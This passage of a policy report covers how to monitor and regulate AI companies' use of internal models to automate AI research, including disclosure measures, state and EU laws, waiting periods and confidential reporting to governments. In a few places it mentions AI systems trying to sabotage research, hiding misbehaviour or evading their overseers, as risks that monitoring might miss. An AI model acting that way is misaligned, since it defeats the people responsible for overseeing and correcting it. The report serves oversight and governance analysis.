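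The paper also identifies a disclosure that could make the dilemma worse. If a company revealed that it had suddenly shifted much of its computing power to internal AI research, its rivals might feel they had to do the same. The paper suggests publishing only a rough summary, or giving the exact figure to regulators or evaluators under a confidentiality agreement.

Companies would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changed significantly. At Anthropic's recent pace of about 29 AECI points a year, its models could gain seven points between reports, more than the average gap of five points that Brinton found between its best internal and public models. The rule about significant changes would therefore matter a great deal, but each company would decide for itself what was significant. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could verify a report without some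 access to the company.

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of AI research automation and rate how practical and sensitive each would be. Tests of how well AI does research tasks are easy to run and reveal little sensitive information. Figures on how a company divides its computing power are fairly easy to collect but highly sensitive. Records of AI systems trying to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour are harder to collect, because the company must first build tools that can detect this behaviour.

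One of the simplest measures is the share of research spending that goes to computing power:

capital share = computing costs for research ÷ total research spending × 100

The share of AI research spending that goes to computing should rise as AI takes over work from people. At OpenAI in 2025, that share was roughly 42%, going by the company's reported research spending of about $19 billion and Epoch AI's estimate of about $8 billion for research computing. The two figures come from different sources, and one year of data can't show a trend. A rising share could also mean that chips had become more expensive or training runs larger, so Chan and colleagues recommend using several measures together.

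Most of the measures would detect automation only after it had happened, and even the full set could miss a turning point. If only one essential job were left to people, such as choosing the direction of research, automating it might barely change the figures but make progress much faster.

In March 2025 METR recommended that the US government measure how far the leading AI companies had automated their research, and prepare in case it might later need to require reports on large training runs. PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks* summarises another METR proposal, under which companies would share more about their training and unreleased models. They could limit sensitive details to governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. METR recognised that requiring this disclosure could discourage companies from looking for risks.

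Voluntary reports reveal the most about careful companies, which have good practices to describe and need the least watching. Careless companies can say nothing or publish only what makes them look good. This is the main reason to make some disclosures compulsory.

### What the law requires for internal models

Some laws already cover models that never leave the company, unlike the release reports described in the previous section. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compared the rules in January 2026 and found three recurring weaknesses. It is often unclear whether a rule covers internal use. The rules are designed for companies that finish a model and then assess it, but internal models can change continuously. Regulators also depend on companies to tell them which models exist.

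| Law | What it requires for internal use | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A published plan for managing catastrophic risk from internal use; confidential risk summaries every quarter; incident reports within 15 days | Does not define "extensive" internal use; no independent check |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A similar plan and similar summaries; incident reports within 72 hours; registration of developers | Does not define "extensive" internal use; no whistleblower protection; registers companies but not their internal systems |
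| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use; reports of serious incidents throughout a model's life | Exempts systems built and used only for scientific research; detailed model reports fall due only when a model reaches the market |
| Proposed US federal law (AIREA) | Lets officials request code, data and model weights | Enforcement applies only to released systems |

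Both state laws require companies to address one of the dangers most specific to internal use, a model evading its overseers. But the quarterly summaries give regulators a company's conclusions rather than the test results behind them. If a company wrongly believes its internal monitoring works, its summary will contain the same mistake.

Illinois has gone further with SB 315, signed in July 2026, which is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits, which begin in 2028, could provide the independent checks that are now lacking if auditors examine internal models and the records of how staff use them. By 2028, though, companies may have automated far more of their research, and an annual audit could miss several generations of models.

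European law is less clear about automated research. When a company uses a system to build its next commercial model, the research also has a commercial purpose. Kwon and Casper read the scientific exemption as covering only systems developed and used solely for scientific research. On that reading, a company's coding agent would not qualify just because researchers use it. Under the Code of Practice, companies are also asked to describe how a model contributes to the development of other models, but that report is not due until the model goes on sale.

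Regulators in other dangerous industries step in before a product reaches customers. Kwon and Casper point out that US nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and that drug companies must submit plans for clinical trials before the trials begin. An AI inspector's job would be harder in one respect, because a company can retrain or copy a model overnight, while a reactor stays in one place and changes slowly.

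### Making companies wait

A law could also limit how companies use new models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. He also suggested a legal waiting period before a company could use a newly trained model to help develop a more capable one. Patel reports that this period could start at 60 to 90 days and later become much longer.

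Patel proposes that no model be allowed to help build its successor until it has been publicly available for at least 90 days. A company could still take time before release to build safeguards, and the public version could refuse to do advanced AI research. Brinton proposes that companies use only publicly released models for internal research, with no waiting period after release. He says this would not slow AI enough by itself.

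A waiting period slows research by less than its length, because staff can keep using the previous model. If that model lets research proceed at one pace and the new model would allow a faster one, then:

delay = length of wait × (1 − old pace ÷ new pace)

Suppose the old model makes research 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one would make it twice as fast. Waiting 14 days to use the new model then sets research back about two days, and waiting 90 days sets it back about two weeks. If a later model raised the speed from 2 times to 5 times the pace without AI, the same waits would set research back about 8 days and 54 days. A fixed waiting period therefore delays research more when a new model brings a bigger jump, which is also when people most need time to study the model.

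The table compares the four rules.

| Rule | Risk of misuse by the public | How others could check it | Cost in competition with foreign rivals | Incentive to release too early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | None added | Evaluators inside the company | Very small | None |
| Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days | None added | Inspectors with access to internal records | Small at first, larger if new models bring bigger jumps | None |
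| Patel's 90 days after release | Higher if safeguards fail | Public release date, plus internal records | The same delay or more, and rivals can learn from the public model | Strong |
| Brinton's released models only | Higher if safeguards fail | Public release date, plus internal records | Mostly what rivals learn from the public model | Strong |

If a company waits without releasing a model, it adds no risk from customers, but the public learns nothing. Under Amodei's proposal, a company could finish a model in secret, study it for three months, and then use it to build the next one without anyone outside the company knowing it existed. The wait would help the company find problems only if it used the time to look for them.

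Patel and Brinton would let the public see the models that do the research, which would also give more people a chance to misuse them. If employees are right that companies cannot safely release their most powerful models, these rules would stop companies from using those models for research at all. Patel thinks the rule should work this way because he considers automated AI research more dangerous than public use. Someone more worried about biological weapons might prefer a rule that kept such models from both the public and the research teams until their safeguards improved.

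Patel's exception for AI research also limits what a release would reveal. If the public version refuses to do advanced AI research, users may learn a great deal about its writing, programming and mathematics, but not about its skill at AI research, which prompted the exception. Outside evaluators would need a version without that restriction to test this skill.

A company could also get around a release-first rule in many ways while technically obeying it. It could release a model at a very high price or to only a handful of customers, or keep training a released model in secret and claim it was unchanged. Kwon and Casper note that companies often use versions internally that comply with any request. The rule would have to specify whether such a version counts as released when the public has only the restricted one. If it doesn't count, researchers might lose a useful tool for finding out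 what a model can really do. If it does, release offers less assurance that the model doing the research is the one the public has tested.

Inspectors would need to know which models researchers used and when to enforce any of these rules. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies report what share of their internal AI use goes to particular groups of models. A similar record for each model would make a breach easier to spot, because an unreleased model should do no capabilities research during the waiting period. But inspectors would still have to distinguish capabilities research from safety testing, and the same experiment can serve both.

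A national rule would not bind foreign developers. Brinton thinks his rule would let the United States keep its lead over China without costing companies much revenue. The arithmetic is consistent with his claim about the lead as long as each new model speeds up research only a little. If each one raised the pace of research as much as the jump from 2 to 5, a 90-day wait would set developers back 54 days per model, and two such waits would use up a three-month lead. Foreign rivals could also learn from the public models. Patel's exception for AI research would make this harder, although rivals could still train their own models on the public models' other answers.

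The most serious objection to the release-first rules is that they encourage companies to release models too early. At present, a company that spends an extra month on safeguards loses a month of sales but can still use the model for research during that month. Under Patel's rule, it would lose the month of research too. The company with the most to gain from automated research would be under the most pressure to decide that its safeguards were good enough. A regulator could reduce this pressure by starting the 90 days only after independent evaluators had approved the safeguards, but companies would then put the same pressure on the evaluators.

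### Telling only the government

Confidential reports to governments seem to avoid the dilemma, since officials can learn about a danger without rivals finding out. Chan and colleagues recommend them for the most sensitive measures, including how companies divide their computing power and how often AI systems try to undermine research. They suggest that governments might combine several companies' figures into an industry average.

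An average hides little when the industry has only a few leading companies. Suppose three companies report what share of their computing power goes to internal AI research, and the government publishes an average of 40%. A company whose own share is 30% can work out that the other two average 45%. With only two companies, each could calculate the other's figure exactly. Governments could publish a broad range instead, or wait until the figures were old, but either would make the information less useful to everyone else.

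Secret reports also do little to help society prepare. Officials can pass on a warning without the details, as they did when they called in the heads of large banks to discuss Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had already announced that model, so the banks could compare the warning with public evidence. A bank that receives only a vague warning about a secret model may not know which systems to repair or whether to take it seriously.

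Officials may also have trouble judging the reports. Anthropic's public risk report in August was more definite than the private version about how far AI had sped up its research, so a regulator who saw only a summary might have had no reason to ask for more. Cotra thinks the science of how people could lose control of AI is so immature that companies' claims are often too imprecise to verify. If so, governments need the underlying evidence, staff who can interpret it, and a way to consult outside experts.

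Governments can also join the race. A government that learns in secret that its companies are far ahead might restrain them, because they could slow down and still be ahead. It might also want the most capable model for its army or intelligence agencies. If it believes that a rival country is close behind, it could press its own companies to move faster, and voters who had never heard of the model could not object.
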